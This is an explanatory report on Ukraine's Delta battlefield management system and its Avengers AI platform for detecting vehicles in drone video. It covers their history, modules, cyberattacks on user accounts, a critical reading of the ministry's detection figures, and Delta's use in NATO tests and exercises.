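# Delta and Avengers: Ukraine's battlefield data system and its AI for detecting targets

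## What are Delta and Avengers, and who built them?

Delta is the battlefield management system of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Its core is a digital map, shared over the internet, that shows soldiers and commanders where Russian and Ukrainian forces are. Delta also has tools for watching drone video, planning drone flights, sending messages and reporting results. Avengers is an artificial intelligence (AI) platform that searches the video in Delta for Russian tanks, trucks and other equipment. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, or Innovation Centre, develops both.

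Avengers connects to Delta through Vezha (Ukrainian for "tower"), the part of Delta that carries live video. When Avengers flags a probable vehicle in a video stream, a person looks at the picture, decides what the object is and places it on the map, where everyone with permission for that map layer can see it. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes this sequence in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. One unit's drone may find a vehicle that another unit then hits.

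A battlefield management system is software that shows commanders and units where forces and targets are, and helps them plan and coordinate. CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares Delta to the British air operations rooms of 1940, where staff combined reports from radar, human observers and gun batteries into one picture of the battle. Delta's users can see such a picture on a phone.

### From volunteer drones to a ministry system

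In 2014, when Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces in the east, a group of volunteers started flying reconnaissance drones for the Ukrainian side. They called themselves Aerorozvidka, "aerial reconnaissance". Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* lists Yaroslav Honchar, Volodymyr Kochetkov-Sukach, Natan Khazin and Dmytro Lisenbart among the founders. Honchar, who now heads the group, told Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, that the drones found targets well enough but the information moved too slowly. A sighting went to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by the time the guns could fire, the target had often gone. To solve this, the group created a shared map on which anyone could mark a target.

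Sources disagree about when work on that map started. CEPA and Liga.Tech, which both interviewed Aerorozvidka's Ruslan Prylypko, say 2015. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, says 2016 (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the data of all its forces). The discrepancy may come from the group's move into the military. According to dev.ua's *The head of the Innovation Center, who founded the part where DELTA*, former career soldier Marat Utiushev organised military unit A2724 with Aerorozvidka members in December 2015. Scroll.media dates the unit to 2016 and says it produced the first version of Delta. So 2016 is the safer date for Delta as software, though the volunteers may well have had the idea, or a prototype, earlier.

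Honchar says that NATO financed the effort, hoping to move Ukraine towards the alliance's own doctrine of rapid coordination. Ebbutt, in *Ukraine's digital natives drive C4 capabilities*, reports that Gerard Elzinga, head of digital capabilities on NATO's digital staff, confirmed in a 2023 talk that a trust fund from the alliance's 2014 summit had supported Delta's development. The sums look modest. A factsheet from NATO (2016) put pledges to the whole fund at about €2.41 million, for a programme that also included airspace security and radios, and it listed "operational situational awareness" as a proposal that donor countries were still assessing. The money probably arrived when the project was already under way, and none of these accounts gives Delta's share.

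Honchar says the Ukrainian army largely resisted the system for years and kept using paper maps and radios. Honchar is hardly a neutral source, but other evidence is consistent with this account. Elzinga described Ukrainian command at the time as rooted in the centralised Soviet approach, with little automation. The military also disbanded A2724 in 2020. In 2021 the ministry launched the Innovation Centre, which Scroll.media treats as the unit's successor.

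After Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Honchar worked from a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv. He used Delta to turn many reports, including tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses, into a current picture of the Russian advance. Méheut and Konovalova write that within days Ukrainian troops were striking its weaker points. The ministry also credits Delta with helping to retake Snake Island and Kherson. The map probably helped, but nobody has measured how much it contributed compared with the artillery, the drones and the Russian army's own mistakes.

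Formal adoption took another three and a half years, and official announcements tend to blur the steps. The government approved Delta for use in the country's defence on 4 February 2023, as The Kyiv Independent reported in *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). CSIS dates Aerorozvidka's handover of Delta to the ministry to the same year. But in October 2022 Militarnyi's *Ukraine unveiled its own Delta situational awareness system* already named the Innovation Centre as the developer, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) credits the Centre with work on Delta since 2016, five years before the Centre existed. These accounts can be reconciled because some of the volunteers became a military unit, whose work then passed to the Centre. Delta's legal standing probably changed more in 2023 than the team behind it did.

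In August 2024 Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, announced Delta's deployment across the whole security and defence sector, which includes the National Guard, border guards and police as well as the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *Rustem Umerov* says both that Delta was already deployed to all units and that it was "set to be integrated" into all forces. The second wording was more accurate. On 6 August 2025 Umerov's successor, Denys Shmyhal, signed an order to deploy Delta at every level and said it would now serve as the "unified source for data exchange" (Ministry of Defence, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*). Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*, noted that it was unclear when Delta would be fully integrated or whether it would become the main command system. Two months after the order, the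 Ministry of Defence's *Denys Shmyhal* reported that the number of units using Delta had grown by nearly 10%, which would have been impossible if every unit had been using it since 2024.

The number of users has grown too. In August 2024 the ministry was aiming for 100,000, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense plans to increase Delta users to 100 thousand*. While Shmyhal was minister, the Ministry of Defence's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports* gave a figure of more than 200,000. This counts registered accounts, not the number of people who log in on a given day. By comparison, CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* gives more than 800,000 authorised military users for Army+, the ministry's app for personnel paperwork.

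### How the Innovation Centre works

The Centre belongs to the ministry's digital branch, and Scroll.media compares it to a medium-sized software company with Delta as its main product. Utiushev led it until the ministry dismissed him in February 2025. His deputy, Lieutenant Colonel Artem Martynenko, then took over. Martynenko, now a colonel, was still overseeing Delta's development in August 2026. The ministry has since opened a separate centre for military AI, but the Innovation Centre developed Avengers.

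The pace of Delta's development is unusual for a defence ministry. Martynenko counted more than 30 software releases in 2022, and CSIS reports more than 40 new features that year. Updates are easier because Delta is a web service, so a change on the servers reaches users without anyone installing equipment in each unit. The Centre also acts on requests from the field. For example, it reworked Delta's secure chat after soldiers complained about it in an Army+ survey. Mobile training teams travel between units to keep users' skills current. CSIS notes some drawbacks of government ownership, including bureaucratic limits on hiring engineers, slow changes to regulations and security demands on developers. Even so, it judges that Delta has developed faster under the ministry than it did under Aerorozvidka alone.

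Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that Ukraine, which relied heavily on private technology firms in 2022, developed Delta partly to keep sovereign control over how it manages a battle.

### The main parts

Scroll.media counted eleven modules in August 2025. Besides Avengers, these do most of the work:

- Delta Monitor is the map, and the oldest part. Users filter it to show, for example, only trenches or electronic warfare stations. Each enemy object comes with a classification, an image and its source, so that a reader can contact the soldier who reported it. CSIS gives the inflow as more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, a number that almost certainly includes repeat sightings.
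- Vezha carries and organises live video from drones and fixed cameras. A Territorial Defence battalion, the 411th, built it for its own use; the Innovation Centre improved it and joined it to Delta in 2024.
- Mission Control is a timetable for drone flights that looks much like a spreadsheet. Crews enter the time, place and purpose of a mission, so that they do not jam one another or compete for the same radio frequencies. The ministry opened it to all Delta users after 300 units had tried it, as dev.ua reported in *Users of the DELTA combat system have gained access*.
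- UA DroneID identifies drones as friendly or hostile, to keep Ukrainian troops from shooting down their own.
- The messaging service offers encrypted chat, and alerts when something changes in an area the user has chosen.
- Mobile device management is a military app store combined with an encrypted compartment on the soldier's phone. An administrator can erase the data remotely if the phone is lost.

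Troops at the front also use Kropyva, a map application that first became popular with artillery units. In a ministry survey, Kropyva and Delta were among the three most used combat systems. CSIS describes the two as complementary because they exchange data across levels of command, but says they are not fully integrated. Rozouvan still called Kropyva popular in August 2025, when Shmyhal's order was meant to make Delta the single channel. Ukraine's public marketplace for military units offers more than 550 types of unmanned system, and CSIS found that many of them send no data to Delta. Their sightings reach the map only if someone enters them by hand.

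### The cloud and its weak points

Delta stores and processes its data on servers in other countries. The developers moved to the cloud after Russian attacks had physically destroyed data centres, according to the Ministry of Defence's *DOU Day 2024 conference*. In February 2023, the government allowed the system to be hosted abroad. A user needs a phone, tablet or computer, an internet connection and a login, which may involve a hardware security key or a second code on the phone. Permissions are tiered, so a platoon and a general staff officer see different amounts of information on the same map.

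Hosting Delta in foreign data centres protects its servers from missiles but makes it more dependent on its internet connection. At the front, that connection is often Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The sovereign control that Bienvenue and colleagues describe therefore covers the software but not the foreign data centres and satellites it depends on. Delta has a mobile application for offline use, and a saved map is useful for a while, but live video and other units' new sightings are unavailable until the connection returns. Andreasen wants any army that adopts the system to train for interrupted cloud access.

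Stolen accounts are the weakness that attackers have exploited. In August 2022 Russian hackers set up a fake Delta site and captured the data of one user who logged in, a Delta developer told The Record (*Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*). On 1 November a pro-Russian group called Joker DPR said it had penetrated Delta itself. The ministry replied the same day that it had detected no breach and that the claim was propaganda (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*).

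The truth seems to lie in between. *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023), by the American security company Recorded Future, examined the images and documents that the group had published and concluded that most of them were probably visible from individual user accounts. Stolen passwords or an insider would explain them, without access to the whole system. The report adds that Ukraine would probably not have adopted Delta three months later if the breach had been serious. That argument is weaker, since a country at war might fix the flaw and keep using the system. The Record also wrote that the hackers had gained "limited access", but it belongs to Recorded Future, which supplies intelligence analysis for Ukraine's war effort, so the two do not amount to independent confirmation.

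A more careful attack followed in December. On the 17th the Innovation Centre alerted CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, which published a warning the next day. According to *UAC-0142 APT targets Ukraine's Delta military intelligence program* (Paganini, 2022), Delta users received messages, some from a hacked ministry email address, telling them to update their security certificates. The attached document led to a program that imitated a certificate installation while it installed two pieces of malware, FateGrab and StealDeal, which steal documents, emails and browser data. A spokeswoman for the Centre told The Record that her team had contained the attack at the preparation stage.

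Captured phones pose a similar problem, because many soldiers use their own devices or donated ones. Anyone with an unlocked phone and an open session can see what its owner could see. Tiered permissions limit the damage, and remote erasure can cut off access if someone reports the loss and the phone is still online. Use of the protected compartment was voluntary when CSIS described it.

The Ministry of Defence's main evidence that Delta is secure is two outside assessments by assessors it did not name. In July 2024, "one of the top international consulting firms" spent a month and a half checking 162 protective measures, according to the ministry's *In Ukraine, for the first time, the cyber security of the combat*. The ministry referred to NATO standards, while *The Ukrainian DELTA combat system has successfully passed a cyber security check* (2024), from BRDO, a Ukrainian policy office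 that helped with the work, specifies standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The second assessment, in early 2026, took two months, also covered Vezha and Avengers, and found no deviations from more than 160 requirements, according to the ministry's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. Such audits establish that the required safeguards exist and work as described. They offer much less assurance against a soldier typing a password into a fake site, and Prylypko, who runs Aerorozvidka's IT department, told Liga.Tech that people are the most vulnerable link.

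## How does Avengers find equipment in video, and how well does it work?

Ukraine's drones film far more video than people can watch. In the Modern War Institute article, Andreasen describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one Vezha dashboard. The operator chose them from a larger pool, by unit and area, because they are relevant to one fight. Nobody can watch thirty feeds closely for hours, so Avengers searches them in the background, along with other connected video, and alerts the operator when one may show a vehicle.

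### From drone video to the map

When Avengers flags a vehicle in video from a reconnaissance drone, an alert flashes beside the feed in Vezha. The operator classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, for example as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown", and then publishes the record to a layer of the Delta map.

Several people can now work on the same record. The drone crew keeps watching, an analyst corrects the classification, and a strike crew checks whether it has the range and the explosives to attack. In Andreasen's example, the local commander has already delegated the authority to strike, so nobody waits for a distant headquarters.

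Méheut and Konovalova watched a similar sequence in an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. Coloured frames marked objects on the live video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. One frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on the map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer then sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

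In both accounts a person put the target on the map, but the accounts differ on what the software did. Andreasen's operator decides whether an object is friendly or hostile, while the software on the regiment's screens apparently made a first guess. That software also marked a person, whereas Andreasen writes that Avengers looks mainly for vehicles and military equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described Avengers the same way when it announced the 2026 security assessment. The reporters do not name the program that drew the frames, which may have been a newer version of Avengers or another tool.

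The record stays useful after the first attack. Another officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a Russian howitzer on the map, with the date it was first sighted, the number of attacks on it and the units that had made them. With this history, the next unit can avoid firing at a gun that is already disabled or repeating an approach that failed. The regiment also found a hidden artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little on their own. Delta's shared map would offer these benefits even if soldiers had spotted every vehicle by eye.

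### AI on the drone itself

Some drone crews see boxes and probable labels on their own display while they fly. Software on the drone or in its control station draws these to help that crew search its own field of view, and the software may have no connection to Delta. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets for this job because the models have to run on cheap chips with little computing power, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Avengers searches video that has already reached Delta, so it does not have to fit on a drone.

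Another separate tool, "pixel lock" software, guides the drone in the last seconds of flight. After a person selects a target, the software follows it in the camera picture and steers the drone towards it, even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they destroy more targets that way. They can choose the exact aim point, cope with a half-hidden vehicle and notice when the tracker has locked on to the wrong thing. Pixel lock also cannot correct earlier mistakes, such as old coordinates, which may send the drone to an empty field.

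The Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian units use to strike targets. The count covers navigation, recognition and guidance tools from many makers, so it is weak evidence about Avengers. Andreasen adds that systems that search for, select and attack a target entirely by themselves are still uncommon.

### What Avengers learns from

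A detector like Avengers learns from examples. People mark the objects in still frames of video and name them, and training then adjusts the model until its own marks agree with theirs as closely as possible. Avengers Labs, the platform that gives companies access to this material, contains 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from August 2026. Most come from Delta. They show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. (The ministry and Andreasen sometimes use the name Avengers Labs for the detector as well.)

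Five million frames can include many pictures of the same vehicle, because a minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500 nearly identical pictures. The ministry has not said how many it takes from each recording. A model would learn much more from a thousand pictures of different tanks in different weather than from a thousand pictures of one tank. The labels also leave out any vehicle that nobody noticed in the video, so the model may be worst at finding vehicles concealed well enough to fool people.

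Outside companies gained access through Resolution No. 310, which Ukraine's government adopted on 12 March 2026. The law firm Asters describes it as an experimental project that opens the ministry's software for training, configuring, testing and assessing AI models. Kravchenko reports in *Ukraine will be the first in the world to allow partners* that companies work on the ministry's platform without access to sensitive databases. Applicants must not be under sanctions, do business in Russia or operate in occupied territory, and their owners and managers must have no Russian ties.

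By August the first companies had signed licences. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that partner countries can also join, and that Britain signed an agreement on access that month. A separate government collection, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on intercepting aerial targets, and the ministry says more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it.

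The ministry names two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course during the final stage. In the other, an unmanned system goes to an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase does not specify whether a person must approve the attack, but *Smart weapons* says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target.

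### How many vehicles does it find?

The best-known figure for Avengers is 12,000 detections a week. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then deputy defence minister for digital development, gave it in the Ministry of Defence's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024) dates the announcement to 23 September 2024, so the figure is more than two years old.

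A Ukrainian officer later gave a figure seven times higher. *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), a report by NATO's communications agency (NCIA), gives 12,000 a week in its own text but quotes Lieutenant Colonel Yelyzaveta Boiko as saying 12,000 a day. The daily figure was probably a slip, because the agency was describing the same system at the same event and the ministry had given the weekly figure less than three months before.

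A detection is one marking of a probable object, so a truck that drives past three drones can produce three detections. Even the lower figure of 12,000 a week cannot be a count of different vehicles, because it would add up to more than 600,000 in a year, far more than Russia could plausibly have in Ukraine.

In late 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence indirectly confirmed that repeats were a problem when it reported that the number of duplicate automatic detections had fallen by 30% in three months. It did not say how many there had been, so it is unclear how common duplicates still are. In the same announcement, it said that data on enemy targets now reached users 45% faster, again without giving a starting value. Taken literally, a 45% increase in speed shortens the wait by about 31%, for example from ten seconds to about seven.

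### What the 70% figure means

Since 2025 the ministry has mostly described Avengers' performance as a percentage, but the wording has changed several times. The Ministry of Defence's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, about a London conference in 2025, says that Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams. In October 2025 Shmyhal, then defence minister, spoke of 70% "accuracy" in detecting unique units of equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. The August 2026 announcement on Avengers Labs claims 70% of "all enemy targets", while *Smart weapons* gives the figure as 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video.

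These are different claims. Engineers usually judge a detector by two numbers. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose that 100 Russian vehicles appear in the video and Avengers finds 70 of them. Its recall is 70%, whatever else it marks by mistake. To get the number of alerts, divide the 70 correct ones by the precision:

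- At 90% precision, Avengers raises about 78 alerts, and 8 of them are false.
- At 50% precision, it raises 140 alerts, and 70 of them are false.

The ministry could truthfully advertise either system as finding 70% of the vehicles, but an operator would trust the first and might soon start to ignore the second. Developers can also raise the share of vehicles found by accepting more false alarms. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and developers can lower the score needed for an alert.

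Most of the ministry's wordings describe recall. The exception is "accuracy", which could mean that 70% of alerts are correct, and that wouldn't show how many vehicles the software misses. The most cautious reading is that Avengers finds about 70% of the Russian equipment visible in the video it processes. "All enemy targets" is too broad, because the software can't detect equipment that no camera has filmed. The phrase is also in the Ukrainian text, which the trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение ("Computer Review") reprinted in *Українські оборонні компанії тренують власний АІ на платформі Avengers Labs* (2026), so it isn't a translation error.

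Oddly, the figure has also stayed at 70% as the ministry's claims have grown. In October 2025 Shmyhal said that work on night-time detection was still under way. By August 2026 the ministry said that the system helped to find targets by day and night, and had widened its claim from equipment to all targets. A new measurement with harder material would probably have given a different result, so the ministry may have kept using an old one.

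Shmyhal called the other standard figure, 2.2 seconds, the average time to detect a unit of equipment. *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article that the ministry wrote for the government site Digital State UA, gives it as "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make it the best case. None of the announcements specifies when the timing starts. It could be when the vehicle enters the picture or when the video reaches the server. Either way, the operator needs additional time to look at the picture.

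### How much of the video does Avengers search?

The August 2026 announcement says Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), from the same summer, says Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If both figures count the same thing, Avengers analyses between 4% and 5% of the video streams in Delta.

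The English version of the second announcement seems to contradict this, since it says that Avengers "provides automatic detection" in streams from the battlefield. But the Ukrainian text, as reprinted in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026), says only that the detection function is *available* for these streams. A unit can presumably have the function without using it on every flight.

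One figure is monthly and the other daily in the Ukrainian texts too, so the gap is not a translation error. But the monthly figure is for "video streams from drones", while the daily one is for "video broadcasts", which may include fixed cameras. A broadcast that drops out and reconnects may also be counted twice. Avengers probably searches only a minority of Delta's video, but 4% to 5% is a rough estimate and the true share could be much higher.

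### No published test

None of the announcements that give the 70% figure includes a false-alarm rate, describes the test video or names an outside evaluator. The outside assessment of early 2026 covered cybersecurity, not detection accuracy.

The false-alarm rate is especially important because most drone video shows empty fields, roads and trees. If a detector produced one false alarm per hour of video, an operator with thirty feeds would get one every two minutes.

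The ministry's claims about difficult conditions are also hard to assess. Its 2024 announcement says that further training was improving detection of tanks camouflaged in forests. The Digital State UA article says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles "even in fog, snow, or low light", but a single success would make that true. Neither text gives the software's success rate in these conditions, or shows how much lower it is than for a tank on an open road.

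None of these claims covers decoys. A detector that marks a convincing inflatable tank as a tank has arguably worked correctly, so a person or another sensor has to find out that it is fake. Andreasen, who wants the US Army to license Delta, still says that units should train with decoys, camouflage, duplicate reports and conflicting classifications.

Even with many false alarms, Avengers could help a great deal by finding 70% of the visible vehicles if nobody would otherwise watch most of the thirty feeds. A fair test would compare it with a tired soldier watching the same screens, but the ministry has not published such a comparison. Users' accounts are encouraging but provide little evidence. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow told Méheut and Konovalova that AI had helped to spot vehicles quickly in a NATO exercise in Estonia, where the attacks were simulated.

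### From report to first shot

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five minutes. This is one officer's recollection, without dates or a sample of fire missions, but it is plausible because the old chain of radio calls was slow and a shared map removes several steps.

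AI can hardly be responsible for most of the improvement. The interval the officer described starts when a unit reports a position, after Avengers has done its work, so it would be no shorter if the software had found the vehicle ten minutes earlier than a person would have. The shared map, direct chat between units and local commanders' authority to fire all affect that interval. Andreasen particularly emphasizes this delegated authority, which an army could introduce without any AI.

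### Assistants and predictions

Ukrainian officials want AI to speed up decisions as well as the search for targets. Danylo Tsvok heads the Defence AI Center "A1", which the ministry launched in March 2026. According to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the military already uses AI tools in its command systems. Tsvok wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command.

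Tsvok's team has built an early piece of this, a chatbot-like assistant named SPECTR that connects to Delta and other software and answers commanders' questions. Méheut and Konovalova reported in August 2026 that commanders were due to start testing it soon for planning attacks.

InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії та прогнозування атак* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry announced two models that NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the Ukrainian armed forces had developed together. "Model 13" uses past data, weather and the current battlefield situation to forecast how intense Russian drone activity near the front will be, where and when drones are likely to appear, and which types. The ministry said that the developers had checked it on real data and that it was ready for integration into the forces' situational awareness systems. "Model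 32" discards impossible options for artillery missions, then proposes and ranks the rest. Ukrainian units had received it as a prototype for testing.

News reports quickly connected Model 13 with Delta. 24 Канал's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* (2026) notes that Business Insider had assumed this connection and that the ministry had not named Delta. Firmer evidence links Delta to what seems to be a different model. Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a program that its technical adviser Talia Beech wrote to study endangered bird populations, then adapted to show where Russian forces concentrate and how they move. In June 2026 the command was helping to integrate it into Delta, but soldiers at the front were not yet using it.

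## How far do NATO and allied forces use Delta?

NATO countries have tested Delta much more than they have used it. Engineers have shown that it can exchange data with many allied systems, and Ukrainian crews have used it in exercises with and against allied troops. Allied countries have so far made only early agreements towards having their own forces rely on Delta for daily work.

News reports often fail to distinguish these stages. The headline of УНН's *Норвегия внедрит украинскую боевую систему DELTA в своей армии* (2026) says that Norway "will introduce" Delta in its army. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway signs letter of intent to test Ukraine's Delta system* (2026) reports that the underlying letter of intent, dated 24 November 2026, allows the Norwegian armed forces to test the system.

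### What NATO's tests check

NATO Allied Command Transformation holds the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) every year. Teams from member and partner countries connect their command software and check that a message from one system keeps its meaning in another. For example, an enemy gun on the Ukrainian map should appear as an enemy gun at the same coordinates on a Polish one.

For this to work, both systems have to support the same standard, an agreed data format. In *Ukraine's Delta battlespace management system may be used in NATO joint planning*, Lieutenant Colonel Boiko of the Innovation Centre told Rozouvan that Delta can send its full picture of the battle in two such formats. The first, NATO Vector Graphics, carries map overlays, the symbols and lines that one system draws and another displays. The second, from the Multilateral Interoperability Programme, is a common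 data model that defines how systems describe what is on the battlefield.

According to CSIS, Ukraine tested one standard in one focus area (a subject such as land or maritime operations) in 2019. It tested one standard in each of its first three years, then four in 2023 and five in 2024, across 13 focus areas. These figures don't show how many tests Delta passed. But NATO Allied Command Transformation says the 2024 team, three people from the defence ministry, proved that Delta could exchange a full operational picture with allied systems, including medical and logistics data. The team wanted to find technical faults before more Western weapons reached Ukraine.

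In 2023 Delta proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries, including three NATO systems. CSIS reports that Delta also proved able that year to exchange data over Link 16, the data link that F-16 fighters and many other Western weapons use. This does not establish that Ukraine's F-16 pilots receive Delta's data during missions.

The exchange with Poland's TOPAZ is closer to practical use. TOPAZ is the fire control system of the Krab howitzer and the Rak self-propelled mortar, both of which Ukraine has. At CWIX in 2024, Delta collected and updated information, including the positions of friendly forces, and sent it to TOPAZ. In principle, a gun crew with this link can see a target, and any friendly troops near it, without anyone retyping coordinates. But the test took place at an exercise, and it does not show how many Ukrainian batteries work this way.

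Interoperability results also go out of date, because Delta's developers release updates many times a year and the other systems change too. *Modern War Demands a Data-Centric, Cloud-Based Command and Control Architecture* (Jessica Ho and Mark Montgomery, Real Clear Defense, 2026) presents the 2023 result, that Delta is interoperable with 15 systems, as current, but a connection that worked in 2023 may need repair by now.

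The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Battle-tested* makes the boldest claim. In its account of a demonstration at a 2025 NATO conference in Helsinki, it reports that NATO representatives called Delta the most interoperable system, even among the alliance's members. The ministry does not name the representatives or give a ranking, so the statement is better treated as praise than as a test result.

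### Ukrainian crews in allied exercises

In September 2024 the Ukrainian navy took Delta to REPMUS, an exercise in Portugal for unmanned systems. The tasks included hunting submarines, clearing mines and protecting underwater infrastructure. CSIS reports that the navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, and on and under the water. Delta also connected to a four-legged robot from the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The vehicles and the software reportedly worked together, but Ukrainians were operating Delta, so the exercise gives little evidence of how well sailors from another navy could have used it.

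Later exercises were mock battles. In May 2025 Ukrainian drone operators "easily defeated" British, Estonian and other NATO troops in the Baltic region, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Meduza's *WSJ* (2026). This was probably the exercise in Estonia where, according to the Ukrainian officer Crow, AI helped to spot vehicles. Meduza's summary omits the scoring rules and the size of the forces, and it credits the drone operators without mentioning Delta. It also reports a similar defeat of Swedish and other NATO troops in spring 2026.

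The US Army held the exercise Combined Resolve at Hohenfels in Germany from 9 April to 10 May 2026. About 3,500 Americans took part, mostly from an armoured brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. They attacked positions held by the training centre's permanent opposing force, which had help from the 412th Nemesis Regiment of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. The number of Ukrainians is not public, but in the Modern War Institute article Andreasen describes a platoon-sized group, which usually means a few dozen soldiers.

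An observer recorded a hit when a drone hovered over a vehicle or came close to it, according to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*. The American vehicles raised dust that gave them away. Ukrainian crews knocked them out so quickly that the organisers had to send them back in as fresh units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, which cites the Journal's report. The two sides repeated the scenario over two weeks. A US Army representative said the Americans gradually improved by spreading out, hiding better and making better use of electronic warfare.

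In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, disputes that the Americans were routed. Watson concedes that the company lost tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, but says it lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted and that Ukrainian drones were already overhead when it drove through the only gate into the training area. The company then left the roads for steep, wooded gullies, where drones had more trouble seeing it. Watson also says that the other side still needed troops on the ground to exploit what the drones saw, and that the skies cleared of drones when the Americans went after the drone crews. Watson has a unit's reputation to defend and saw only one company's part of the fight, but these points are specific and fit the Army's account of gradual improvement.

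### What a simulated strike leaves out

Under the hovering rule, every drone that gets close enough destroys its target, but real drones often fail to. The warhead may fail, the armour may hold, or the pilot may lose the picture in the last few metres. When Méheut and Konovalova watched three drones from the Ukrainian command post, the first one missed. The rule ignores such failures, so it probably exaggerates the defenders' success.

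Jamming is also hard to reproduce in an exercise. The Americans had standard electronic warfare equipment, but they lacked the Russian army's years of experience in jamming Ukrainian drones. Drone crews that revealed their position in the exercise were in no danger from enemy fire, while at the front they may be killed. Some of the artificial conditions helped the Americans, since their "destroyed" vehicles came back with experienced crews.

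It is even harder to say how much of the result was due to Delta. Euromaidan Press and Meduza emphasise drones, dust and combat experience. Andreasen gives Delta a large role, but lists it beside constant reconnaissance, specialised crews, direct communication and the authority to strike without asking a distant headquarters, and calls the lesson "organizational". Halfway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and were just as effective in attack. That suggests the advantage came from the crews, although they may well have kept using Delta. To separate Delta's effect from that of the crews, the organisers would have to give Delta to American crews and have the Ukrainians fight without it.

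Some American officers also doubt that the result would carry over to another war. They told the Journal that drones dominate in Ukraine because the front hardly moves, and that tanks would regain their value in a war of manoeuvre. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, argues instead that drones stopped the front from moving. The dispute matters for Delta because its long record of each target is probably most valuable where both armies stay in place.

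The German army tried Delta in October 2026, in drone exercises with several European partners. Defence minister Boris Pistorius announced this in Brussels on 17 November and said that Ukrainian instructors and advisers had made the exercises possible (Safronov, 2026, *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*). Safronov's report contains no rules, scores or comparison with German software, so it doesn't show how well Delta performed. The instructors' help also makes it uncertain how well the Germans would have done without Ukrainian support.

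### Praise from Washington

In January 2025 Danielle Moser, a spokeswoman for NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Rozouvan that Delta "has not been adopted/adapted by NATO", though the alliance could use it to plan joint operations. A month earlier the Innovation Centre had presented Delta and Avengers as an exhibitor at NATO Edge, the conference of NATO's communications agency.

Delta's strongest endorsement from an allied official came from US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who called it "absolutely incredible" before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May 2026. He said that it connects every drone, sensor and weapon platform in a single network, and added, "Ours does not," according to the committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Army Secretary praises Ukraine’s Delta system* reports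 that he also said the Army had learned a lot from the Ukrainians at the recent exercise in Germany.

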